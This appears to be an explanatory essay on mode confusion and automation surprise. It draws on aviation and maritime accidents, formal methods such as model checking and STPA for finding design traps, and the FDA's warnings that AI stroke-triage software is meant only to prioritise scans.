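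The officers encountered these clues one at a time over many hours, among other observations that fitted the expected route, so the clues were harder to recognize then than they are in a list. Most also had an innocent explanation. For example, a radar can fail to pick up a buoy. But even without hindsight, it was a failure to give the master a false answer about the buoys, because he had asked in order to get a check that did not depend on the GPS.

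The NTSB put the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the owner's training, the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had learned the system during three weeks of general on-the-job training, with no set curriculum or exam. Investigators also found the depth alarm set to zero, as the crew normally did in port. At its usual setting of three metres beneath the keel, the alarm should have sounded as the ship crossed other shoals in the last hour.

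The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding* reported that, during its investigation, the NTSB urged ship operators to review the design of their integrated bridges. The NTSB sent its final recommendations to the owner, the US Coast Guard, both manufacturers and the bodies that set technical standards. After the accident, the Royal Majesty received an additional navigation receiver. The ship already had a working Loran-C that would have exposed the error, but a second receiver helps only if a person or device compares the two.

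### Überlingen, 2002: two instructions and no clear order of priority

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Everyone on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by their transponder signals. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If a collision still threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

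The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute almost second by second from the recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down when, just as the controller finished, the aircraft's TCAS issued "climb, climb". At the same moment, the Boeing's TCAS issued "descend, descend", and its crew obeyed.

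A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain, an instructor supervising the flight, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either advisory, then repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Tupolev and the Boeing both kept descending. When TCAS strengthened its instruction to "increase climb" eight seconds before impact, the copilot objected again.

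The display correctly showed what TCAS was calling for, and this was not a mode error. The captain may not have known that a TCAS instruction meant the other crew was probably receiving the opposite one. The controller's instruction was not coordinated in this way, and it relied on older information because his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. When he told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, it had already descended about 400 feet below that.

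The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found that the rules on whether a TCAS advisory or a controller's instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use their best judgement to resolve a conflict. ICAO's warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory appeared in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but it also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

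The Tupolev's manual gave conflicting guidance. One passage described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. When the controller and TCAS disagreed, a pilot who had read both passages could feel both obliged to follow the controller and forbidden to do so.

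The BFU listed the state of these rules among the systemic causes of the accident, but did not claim to know that they determined the captain's choice. It offered three possible reasons for that choice. He may have had great confidence in air traffic control, doubted that an advisory entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive a complementary advisory. The BFU could not decide between these or rule out a combination. The contradiction in the documents is well established. It plausibly influenced the captain, but this is unproven. Clearer rules would have helped most if he doubted his authority to disobey the controller. If he simply trusted the controller more than the advisory, he might have needed practice as well as clearer rules.

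The captain had little experience with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and he had made only four flights abroad that year in aircraft that carried it. The crew's TCAS course included no simulator sessions. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises, which were typical of the industry, never included an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction.

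The conflict was foreseeable. When the collision happened, Law (2002) was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1*, a safety notice for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. The bulletin described an earlier event in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to an advisory, and urged all crews to follow advisories. Specialists therefore already held the view that the captain should have climbed, so that judgement does not rest on hindsight alone. It is less clear whether he could have been expected to know this. The BFU wrote that, from his point of view, it was understandable that he regarded his decision as correct.

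Several problems in air traffic control allowed the two aircraft to come so close. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A faulty telephone system had distracted him while he dealt with a delayed flight. The BFU calculated that he needed to order the descent a minute earlier than he did to keep the aircraft properly separated.

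TCAS could also reverse both instructions when a crew flew the wrong way, but it could not do so here. A reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft that had started lower be more than 100 feet above the other. Because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS, both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so this condition was not met. The designers had set strict conditions because frequent reversals would have undermined pilots' trust.

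After the accident, ICAO revised its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported Eurocontrol's view that only fundamentals such as avoiding the ground take precedence over an advisory. It also reported that Eurocontrol called for rules enforced in common across Europe. A later version of the software, TCAS II version 7.1, improved the reversal logic for cases where two aircraft move in the same direction, which can happen when one crew follows the wrong instruction. Europe made this version compulsory from December 2015.

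### Air France 447, 2009: a warning that stopped too soon

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

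The stall warning depends on the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and small vanes on the fuselage measure that angle. The vanes are unreliable in very slow air, so the computers reject their readings when the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, and the warning stops. An airliner in normal flight never comes near that speed, but flight 447's measured airspeed fell below it while the aircraft was falling steeply with its nose up.

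The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct way to begin a recovery, the measured speed rose, the computers again treated the angle of attack as valid, and the warning came back. Someone who took the warning at face value would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing a stall and that raising it would end it. Silence ruled out a stall only within the range of speeds where the warning worked, and nothing in the cockpit showed that the aircraft had left that range.

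It is uncertain how much this misled the crew. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) concluded in its 2012 final report that the pilots never identified the stall, and they did not mention the warning aloud. The aircraft entered the stall while the warning was sounding, so the silence cannot explain how they got into trouble. It could only have made recovery harder afterwards, and the BEA thought that by then even a very determined crew who understood the situation might not have regained control.

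The bureau considered several reasons why the pilots might have ignored the warning at first. They had little training in recognising stalls, particularly at high altitude. Brief warnings at the start of the event may have seemed false. The pilots may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

Another possible influence was the flight director. Its steering bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and returned whenever enough of them agreed, even if those readings were wrong. When the bars returned, they sometimes indicated a climb. The BEA thought this might have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling up and persuaded the crew that doing so was right. But the flight recorder did not store the bars' positions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them and could not establish whether the pilot was following the bars. They recommended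 that recorders store this information.

A stall warning can be false, as it was in the Lion Air crash of 2018. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes how the captain's stall warning went off as the aircraft left the runway and continued throughout the flight, although the aircraft was not stalling, because a sensor on his side was sending false readings. His crew had to work out that a continuous warning was wrong, whereas the crew of flight 447 had to recognise that a warning was right, and later that the aircraft was still stalled even though the warning had stopped. Crews have to make these judgements in flight, without the hindsight available to investigators.

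Misread warnings were only one factor in the Air France accident. Airlines had already reported airspeed tubes of this type icing up, and replacement had begun shortly before the flight. The captain had just left for his rest period when the trouble began, leaving the two copilots alone in the cockpit, and the BEA found that he had not clearly assigned their roles. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. When the autopilot disconnected in this way, the A330 also lost the protection that normally keeps it from stalling, and the crew may not have understood this.

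The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered the replacement of the airspeed tubes within months. Manufacturers and regulators rewrote the stall procedure so that pilots first lower the nose, whereas much of the earlier training had emphasised adding power and losing as little height as possible. Regulators in Europe and the United States later required airline pilots to train in recovering from stalls and other loss of control. EASA also acted to keep A330 crews from re-engaging the autopilot when the measured airspeeds agreed but were wrong. The BEA recommended that regulators review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds and consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, on which the warning depends.

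## Why does it happen, and can analysis find it before use?

Four design features recur in cases of mode confusion: an input with more than one effect, a mode change the user did not command, a hidden condition for that change, and weak feedback about it. All four occurred within a few seconds in one simulator flight. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses that flight to show how a computer can search a design for mode confusion before anyone uses it.

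The flight was part of a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain had clearance to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000. He selected 5,000, which armed a limit on the climb, and set the autopilot to climb at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a chosen airspeed instead. Three seconds later the autopilot switched itself into a levelling mode, which flies the curve from a climb into level flight. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

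In fact the limit had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering levelling mode, which was meant to stop the climb instead. The captain then turned the wheel, which switched the autopilot from levelling mode back to vertical speed mode. The limit was still disarmed, so nothing remained to stop the climb.

### Four design causes in one climb

For most of the climb, turning the wheel would have changed only how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Once the levelling mode was active, the same movement also meant the aircraft would not level off there. A pilot can manage a control with two effects if he knows which one applies, but here the effect changed when the autopilot changed mode by itself. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, and her colleagues call this kind of mode change an indirect mode transition. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and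 Lankenau, 2004), it is one of six design features that Leveson's group associates with mode confusion. The others are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects.

The mode change depended on how close the aircraft was to 5,000 feet, much as it had at Bangalore. The captain had just called for the flaps and slats to be retracted and had no particular reason to watch for the mode change. On another autopilot that Rushby analysed, the vertical speed mode limits a climb only if the selected altitude is "ahead" of the aircraft. If the pilot selects an altitude that the aircraft has just passed, the climb has no limit.

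Systems that only give advice can have hidden conditions too. Swedish air traffic controllers use software that predicts how each aircraft will climb and descend, and warns of conflicts. *Safety Assessment 2030* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2024), the final report of a project on automation in air traffic control, shows two predictions, one that allows for a military area and one that ignores it. The software can produce either for the same flight, depending on its settings and inputs. A controller who does not know which one is displayed may misjudge where the aircraft will be.

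The only sign that the MD-88 captain could now cancel the limit by accident was that the label "ALT" disappeared from one window of the mode display, and a blank window is easy to miss. But a better display could not have prevented the captain's action, because a tenth of a second is too short to read a label and react. It could have helped only afterwards, in the 15 seconds or so before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

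### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's model

An analyst can look for such traps systematically by describing both the autopilot and the user model as *state machines*, which are sets of states with rules for what each event does in each state. The analyst feeds the same events to both machines and compares the prediction that matters for the task, in this case whether the climb will stop at the selected altitude. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events makes the two predictions differ. Other differences between the machines do not count, because a pilot needs to know only enough about the autopilot to make that prediction.

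Rushby gave his imaginary pilot two reasonable beliefs. One was that the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, while the limit determines whether the climb stops. The other was that an armed limit stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. This user model leaves out the levelling mode altogether, which is harmless as long as its predictions are right. The actual autopilot will stop the climb if the limit is armed or the levelling mode is active. Rushby therefore required the user model to predict a stop exactly when at least one of those conditions holds. Three events are enough to break the rule:

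| Event | Autopilot's mode | Limit armed? | Will the autopilot stop the climb? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | **Yes** |

In the third row, the autopilot disarms the limit, but the pilot's prediction is still correct because the levelling mode would stop the climb. The mismatch appears only when the pilot does something he believes will just change how the aircraft climbs.

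Murφ, a program from Stanford University, found this sequence using rules Rushby wrote for each event. It applies events in every possible order until it either breaks a stated requirement or runs out of new states. Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search *model checking*. The search took only 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time because Rushby had left out nearly everything about flying. His description contains no altitudes or speeds, only events such as "near" and "arrived", and its variables allow just 16 combinations: four autopilot modes, a limit that is armed or not, and a pilot who expects a stop or does not.

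A test pilot in a simulator is far more realistic than Rushby's imaginary one, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more faults than a partial search of the real system. The simplification can cause false alarms. For example, his rules allow the aircraft to "arrive" before it is "near", so the search may report a sequence that could never happen in flight and that someone must then discard. He also says he does not know whether his rules match the real MD-88 autopilot.

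### What happened when Rushby repaired the design

The results from Rushby's attempts to fix the design are more persuasive than the rediscovery of a problem that a crew had already run into. Leveson and Everett Palmer, the NASA researcher who had reported the incident, had suggested keeping the limit armed until the autopilot went into altitude hold. Rushby made that change, ran the search again and found a new mismatch. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot would disarm the limit while the pilot still expected it to be armed. Leveson and Palmer had examined their design by hand and did not report this problem, though they had warned that the repair might have unwanted effects.

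Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended the limit. The next search found that pressing the arming button again, which normally cancels the limit, would not stop the aircraft from levelling off if the levelling mode was already active. He then made the autopilot ignore the button during that mode, and the search finished without finding an error.

That clean result depends on the assumption that the pilot already knows the button does nothing during the levelling mode. In Rushby's rules, pressing it in that mode affects neither the autopilot nor the pilot's expectation. A real pilot might press it and believe that he had cancelled the limit, much as six of Sarter and Woods's pilots expected the approach button to cancel the approach mode.

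Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reverses what the pilot believes about the limit, which produced many mismatches. He then added a light that showed whether the limit was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. None of the pilot's actions then had an unexpected result. The analysis shows that the light gives the pilot enough information, but not that a busy pilot would look at it.

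### When the user's knowledge is correct

Rushby's imaginary pilot made an error because his mental model was incomplete, but Degani's cruise control could surprise even a driver who understood it perfectly. Andre and Degani analysed the incident with a framework that Degani had developed with Kirlik and Shafto. They argue that a user needs three things to predict a machine's next action: an accurate model of its states, a way to sense the events that change them, and a way to keep track of the current state. They also require the display to let the user track the current state without relying on memory.

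The analysis describes the car and the driver together. When a driver is doing 60 with a foot on the accelerator, the cruise control may be switched on with no speed set, so that the driver alone controls the speed, or it may be engaged at 40, with the driver overriding it. The switches are in the same position in both cases, so the driver cannot tell from them whether the car will slow freely or only to 40 after releasing the accelerator.

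The system is therefore *non-deterministic* to a driver who has forgotten setting the speed, meaning that the same action in what looks like the same situation can have different results. Better teaching would not solve this, because the driver knows how cruise control works but not what state it is in. The antibiotic calculator would have the same defect if its screen did not show whether the amount was for a whole day or a single dose.

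### Which mismatches matter, and where they come from

Bredereke and Lankenau think it is too strict to require the user's predictions to match the machine's behaviour completely. A caller who dials a number cannot predict whether they will hear a ringing tone or an engaged tone, but they expect one of the two, so neither is a surprise. Their definition therefore requires that the machine do nothing the user model rules out and refuse nothing the user model requires. Computer scientists call this one-way relation *refinement*. Bredereke and Lankenau call any breach of it an automation surprise, and a breach that matters for safety a mode confusion.

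By this definition every confusion is a surprise, although in the paper's own example the confusion comes first. In that example, a machine has four modes and the user knows about only three. The user model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the user sees nothing unexpected until the fourth.

Their definition also compares the user's expectations with what the user perceives of the machine, which may differ from what the machine does. They derive four causes of confusion from this definition. A user can have wrong knowledge of the system, leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task, fail to observe an event, or lose track while applying a correct model. A doctor using the antibiotic calculator might wrongly believe that it covers children. She might know that it does not, but leave that detail out of her thinking on a busy ward. She might overlook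 the words "per day", or forget that she had changed the switch. An incident report could record the same wrong dose in each case.

Bredereke and Lankenau tried their method on Rolland, a powered wheelchair with software that steers around obstacles. Lankenau, who had driven it extensively, supplied the user model. They found one problem while still writing down what a driver can perceive. In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards, so the software may brake or steer to avoid an obstacle behind the driver's head. The driver cannot see the obstacle and does not know why the wheelchair has changed course.

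The automated search then found two confusions that were new to the researchers. In the first, a driver feels the joystick move at once but senses the wheelchair's response later, and can give a second command in between. The second arose because Lankenau believed that the wheels always returned to straight ahead when the wheelchair stopped, but a driver can turn them before setting off. A driver who waits until the wheelchair is moving may not be able to turn tightly enough to miss a nearby obstacle.

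They dealt with the steering problem by correcting Lankenau's knowledge rather than changing the wheelchair. Further checks, some covering about 100,000 states, found no more confusions. They acknowledge that this proof holds only for one user, and only while his beliefs stay the same. Lankenau had also seen the source code, so the case is poor evidence of what ordinary wheelchair users would misunderstand. It does show that the method can handle a real machine of moderate complexity.

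### Methods that do not need a state machine

The wheelchair had no requirements document, so its developers had to work out its rules from the source code. A hospital that buys a decision aid may not be able to do even that. Less formal methods can start from a description of who controls what, or from a conversation with the people who will use the system.

Leveson's System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control that can occur even when every component works. An analyst draws the people and machines that control a process, along with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. Each controller has a *process model*, which for a person means beliefs about the state of the process. The analyst asks when a command would be unsafe, and then what could lead a controller to give it anyway. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification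 of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA to systems in which people and automation share control, and applied it to the Boeing 777 autopilot. They used it to identify inappropriate feedback and other sources of confusion, and to write requirements that would remove them.

Applied to the MD-88 climb, the analysis might start with the command to change the vertical speed, which is unsafe while the autopilot is levelling off. The analyst would ask what a pilot would have to believe to give that command, and an obvious answer is that the limit is still armed. The analyst would then ask which feedback could correct that belief, and the vanishing label looks inadequate. One possible requirement is that the limit stay in force until the aircraft is level. This reasoning takes no programming and can start from an early sketch of the design. But the analyst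 has to think of each unsafe command and mistaken belief, whereas Rushby's search covered every sequence his rules allowed. The problem that Leveson and Palmer did not report shows that careful people can easily miss an interaction, even in a small system.

Researchers on the Swedish project wanted a method that safety assessors could use in a workshop. They reviewed 17 established safety assessment methods and found that 15 offered no explicit help with automation surprise. STPA was one of the two that did. The researchers also surveyed 48 air traffic controllers, whose tools mostly supply information rather than act on it. The controllers reported surprises too, and they mentioned false or unclear displays more often than the Dutch pilots had. None of the surprises had caused aircraft to come too close together.

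Meyer and colleagues decided that assessors should look for mistaken expectations rather than surprise, because a mistaken expectation may go unnoticed. They called the mismatch a *discrepancy of expectation* and treated it as the hazard. Surprise then offers protection, because an operator who notices the discrepancy can still correct it. A colleague may also notice it. Their definition includes discrepancies caused by technical faults, but they left those to existing methods and concentrated on cases where the equipment works as specified.

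To find such cases, assessors list the *critical cues*, the information an operator uses to make safety-critical decisions. In a decision aid, a cue might be a recommendation or a warning. Assessors then combine each cue with a "corruption mode", a way it could mislead, such as "too late", "too many" or "too similar".

The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in 2014 is an example of the problem the project was looking for. After controllers lost the aircraft's transponder signal, the airline's operations centre gave them positions from its flight-tracking system. The controllers took these to mean that the aircraft was still flying and reporting its position, probably over Cambodia. Over two hours after the signal had disappeared, the operations centre explained that the positions were projections and not reliable for locating the aircraft. The airline had never meant the tracker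 for safety-critical decisions. In the project's terms, a projected position was too similar to a reported one. The controllers had misjudged the tracker's advisory scope, but the tracker had not changed mode, so a search for unexpected mode changes would have missed the problem.

The project tried the method in workshops on three systems. The method was easier to apply to an AI aid for en route decisions and a highly automated tower assistant than to a system that lets one controller manage several airports remotely. The remote system had the least automation, and the experts struggled to say what the automation was or to identify anything they would call an expectation. That is a concern for decision aids, since people may not think of a screen that only displays information as automation.

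### Do people have a fixed model to compare?

All of these methods start by writing down what the user expects. Dekker's contrast between individual cognition and shared sensemaking leads to the objection that people may not have a settled expectation to write down. On the sensemaking account, a crew works out what is happening as the flight goes on, from the instruments, each other's remarks and the results of their own actions. A surprise begins when their current explanation stops fitting what they observe. How well they recover depends on how the people and equipment work together, so giving one pilot a more accurate model addresses only part of the problem.

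De Boer and Dekker tested the two accounts against their survey of Dutch pilots and concluded that the answers fitted sensemaking better. The survey is a weak test because it relied on pilots' memories and treated reported malfunctions as misunderstandings. Rankin, Woltjer and Field gathered more detail by interviewing 20 pilots about 48 surprises. The pilots found it hard to detect disturbances that built up slowly until the autopilot disconnected, or to make sense of conflicting data when several things failed at once. A simple state machine changes only when an event occurs, so it does not easily represent a slow build-up that nobody experiences as an event, such as the Royal Majesty's drift.

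A fixed user model also leaves out how people learn, forget and shift their attention under pressure. Hourizi and Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau discuss, argue that users look for evidence that confirms the mode they already expect. Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their definition covers this as faulty observation, but admit that the bias would be hard to specify precisely. An analyst who does not know when the bias will occur gains little from being able to represent it in a formula.

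Most of the formal examples also model only one user. At Überlingen the captain, the copilot and the controller each had different information, and no single person's model explains what happened. Rushby suggested extending his method to a pilot and a controller with separate models. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. This supplies some of the missing detail, but someone still has to decide in advance how the simulated people will behave.

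Rushby's best defence is that he was looking for error-prone designs and did not claim to describe any particular pilot's mind. He thinks most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible user model could represent it accurately. The defence is convincing when a search finds a mismatch, because if a simple and reasonable belief leads to a climb without a limit, the designer has something to fix, whichever account of cognition is correct. It is weaker when a search finds nothing, because users may hold beliefs that the analyst never considered.

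Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues report in *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* that de Boer and Dekker found the same pattern behind both accounts: automation that acts without an immediate instruction, gaps in users' understanding of it, and weak feedback. A designer can therefore work on mode changes and feedback before the dispute is settled. The dispute matters more for deciding whom to study. An analyst who accepts the sensemaking account would watch a whole crew or ward team working with its equipment before deciding what any one person needs to know.

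### Can these methods handle a learned system?

A machine-learning system often has no boundary at which its advice stops being valid. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of patients under 70 and 80% of patients over 85, with accuracy falling gradually in between. There is no particular age at which it becomes unreliable. A single wrong answer doesn't prove that the doctor misunderstood the classifier, because she knew it would sometimes be wrong. Her mistake would be to misjudge how often it is wrong for patients of a given age.

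Refinement handles error rates badly. If the user model allows the classifier to be right or wrong on any patient, a classifier that is wrong every time still satisfies it. Probabilistic model checking can calculate with error rates, but it cannot supply them, so somebody first has to measure them in each group of patients.

Experience will not quickly correct the doctor's expectation either. If she expects 95% accuracy and the classifier is right for only 80% of her oldest patients, she has about a 38% chance of seeing at most one error in ten of them, which would look close to what she expected. This assumes that she eventually learns the correct diagnosis for every patient and that the errors are independent.

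Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose questions for analysing AI advice during design. They ask how often the output is acceptable, whether unacceptable outputs follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same result. They also ask how much a small change in the input alters the output, how the system reports its confidence, and how its performance declines near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. A separate question is whether people use the output as the designer intended. These questions suit a learned system better than a list of modes does, because most of them can be answered by degree.

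Their worked example is an invented AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. Small changes in the data could make it revise the order repeatedly, and data near the limits of the conditions it was designed for could make its recommendations worse. Controllers might then ignore it, or follow it without understanding it. The researchers suggest warning the user near those limits, but note that the limits may be hard to detect and that validating them is still an open research problem. Because the example is invented, it illustrates how to ask the questions but provides no evidence on whether asking them prevents errors.

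The ordinary software around a learned model is easier to check. It may withhold results for children, reject images from an untested scanner, or show the same blank space when the model finds nothing and when the model has not run. These states are distinct and follow definite rules, so a search like Rushby's could find a sequence in which a doctor wrongly takes a blank space to mean that the model has checked the patient.

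## Do clinicians know what an AI tool's output is for?

Some clinicians probably don't know, but nobody seems to have counted them. The best-known warning is a letter the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022). It covered software that checks brain scans for a common cause of stroke and alerts doctors to suspicious ones. The FDA suspected that some users did not know the software was intended only for this.

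These strokes happen when a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). Specialists can often pull the clot out through a catheter (a thrombectomy), but brain cells die while the patient waits. To find the blockage, hospitals inject a dye and take a CT angiogram, a scan that shows which arteries the dye has reached. The scan may then sit in a queue until a radiologist can read it. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal says he may have 40 urgent scans on his list at any moment and finds it very helpful when software suggests which to open next.

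### What the FDA authorised in 2018

In February 2018, the FDA created a new device category for Viz.ai's ContaCT software. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *ContaCT* page, the hospital's computers sent a copy of each scan to a server, where the software traced the large arteries and measured how far the dye extended along them. If the dye-filled stretch was shorter than 60 millimetres, suggesting a blockage, a stroke specialist received a notification with a link to a compressed copy of the images.

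The FDA required the specialist who received that notification to look at the full-quality images on a diagnostic screen and evaluate the patient before making any decision about care. She could not rely on the software "to make or confirm diagnosis". The software did not mark the suspected blockage on the scan or remove any scan from the radiologist's queue.

The FDA's case that the software was safe depends on that queue. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner, and a false one takes a little of her time. If the software misses a blockage, a radiologist still finds it in the usual way. This reasoning fails if a doctor takes the lack of an alert as good news and is less careful with the scan than they would have been without the software.

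Viz.ai's evidence suited this limited purpose. The company tested the software on 300 stored scans, half of which showed a blockage. The software flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage (its *sensitivity*) and correctly left 89.6% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). In 44 correctly flagged cases, the notification came an average of about 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes under usual care. That is a large gain even if the software misses about one blockage in eight, as long as someone else finds the blockages it misses.

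The statement of intended use left out an important limit by referring to a "large vessel occlusion" without listing the arteries. A careful reader would have learned that ContaCT does not diagnose, but not whether it covered, for example, the basilar artery at the back of the brain. Viz.ai later renamed the product Viz LVO, and a later clearance recorded by Innolitics still includes the restriction on diagnosis.

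### What the FDA's letter does and does not establish

The 2022 letter covered all stroke software of this type. The FDA reminded providers that the software only helps them decide which scans to read first, that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that a product may not cover every artery in the brain. It advised anyone unsure which arteries a product covered to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer. The agency warned that using the software for anything other than prioritising scans could lead to missed diagnoses, injury and death.

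It cited "information from real-world use" as evidence that providers misunderstood the software, but did not describe that information, which might have been a handful of complaints or a great many. The rules for this type of device would not have produced a figure for how many users misunderstood it either, because they required manufacturers to state the software's limitations and describe the training users needed, but not to check that users had understood.

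In July 2023 the FDA added a newly published study to the letter and left its advice unchanged. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst et al., 2023) examined two products, each at a different stroke centre. It compared the software's results on consecutive CT angiograms from suspected stroke patients with the original radiology reports.

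The results depend heavily on which arteries count. The internal carotid artery carries blood into the head and feeds the middle cerebral artery. The first stretch of the middle cerebral artery is called M1, and its branches beyond a fork are called M2.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Sensitivity reported by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
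| Sensitivity found: carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity found: carotid, M1 and M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity found: all the large arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital B, the software performed slightly better on carotid and M1 blockages than its manufacturer had reported. Across all the large arteries, both products missed about four in ten blockages. Many of these misses may not be malfunctions, because the software may never have been meant to cover the other arteries. Such misses are dangerous only if the patient's doctor assumes the software covers those arteries.

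Doctors could easily make that assumption. The manufacturer's figures at hospital B, which match those in ContaCT's authorisation, did not specify the arteries. At hospital A, the manufacturer named the middle cerebral artery, which includes M2, so a doctor could reasonably expect 97% sensitivity there too. But the product at hospital A also fell short on the carotid and M1, a performance problem that doctors could not have discovered from the label.

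Kunst and colleagues measured how well the software worked by comparing its results with radiology reports. That comparison cannot show what the doctors believed, so adding the study to the letter did not supply the evidence the FDA lacked. The closest survey figure comes from the European Society of Radiology. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025) reports that only 29% of respondents who had deployed AI devices considered themselves familiar with device regulation and the monitoring of products already on sale. This figure does not measure whether radiologists know what a product is for, since they can know that without knowing about regulation or monitoring.

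There are at least good reasons to expect confusion. The American College of Radiology, whose members worked on the study with FDA researchers, pointed out in a news item that the results often reach doctors through the manufacturer's own phone app, almost immediately and with "minimal to no warning" that they are for triage only (ACR, 2023). A doctor may then act before any radiologist has checked the result. The College represents radiologists, who have a professional interest in not being bypassed, but anybody with the app could check the claim about missing warnings.

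Bansal thought any over-reliance probably came from people trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. Finding a blockage can mean following tiny vessels from one slice of the scan to the next, which is hard on a smartphone in a bright room. Stroke specialists also differ in how much practice they have at reading these scans. So a doctor may rely on the alert partly because it is hard to check, even if she knows she should check it. That would be closer to automation bias than to confusion about the software's purpose.

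### What an unflagged scan means

The FDA warns that the software cannot rule out a blockage, and published results make it possible to estimate how often it misses one. Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, followed the Viz.ai product for a year in a hospital network based in Charlotte, North Carolina. They compared its output on 3,851 patients' scans with the neuroradiologists' reports. The software flagged 281 scans and left 3,570 unflagged.

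| Arteries counted | Scans with a blockage | Flagged | Missed | Share of unflagged scans with a blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carotid and M1 | 220 | 172 | 48 | 1.3% (1 in 74) |
| Carotid, M1 and nearest part of M2 | 358 | 217 | 141 | 3.9% (1 in 25) |

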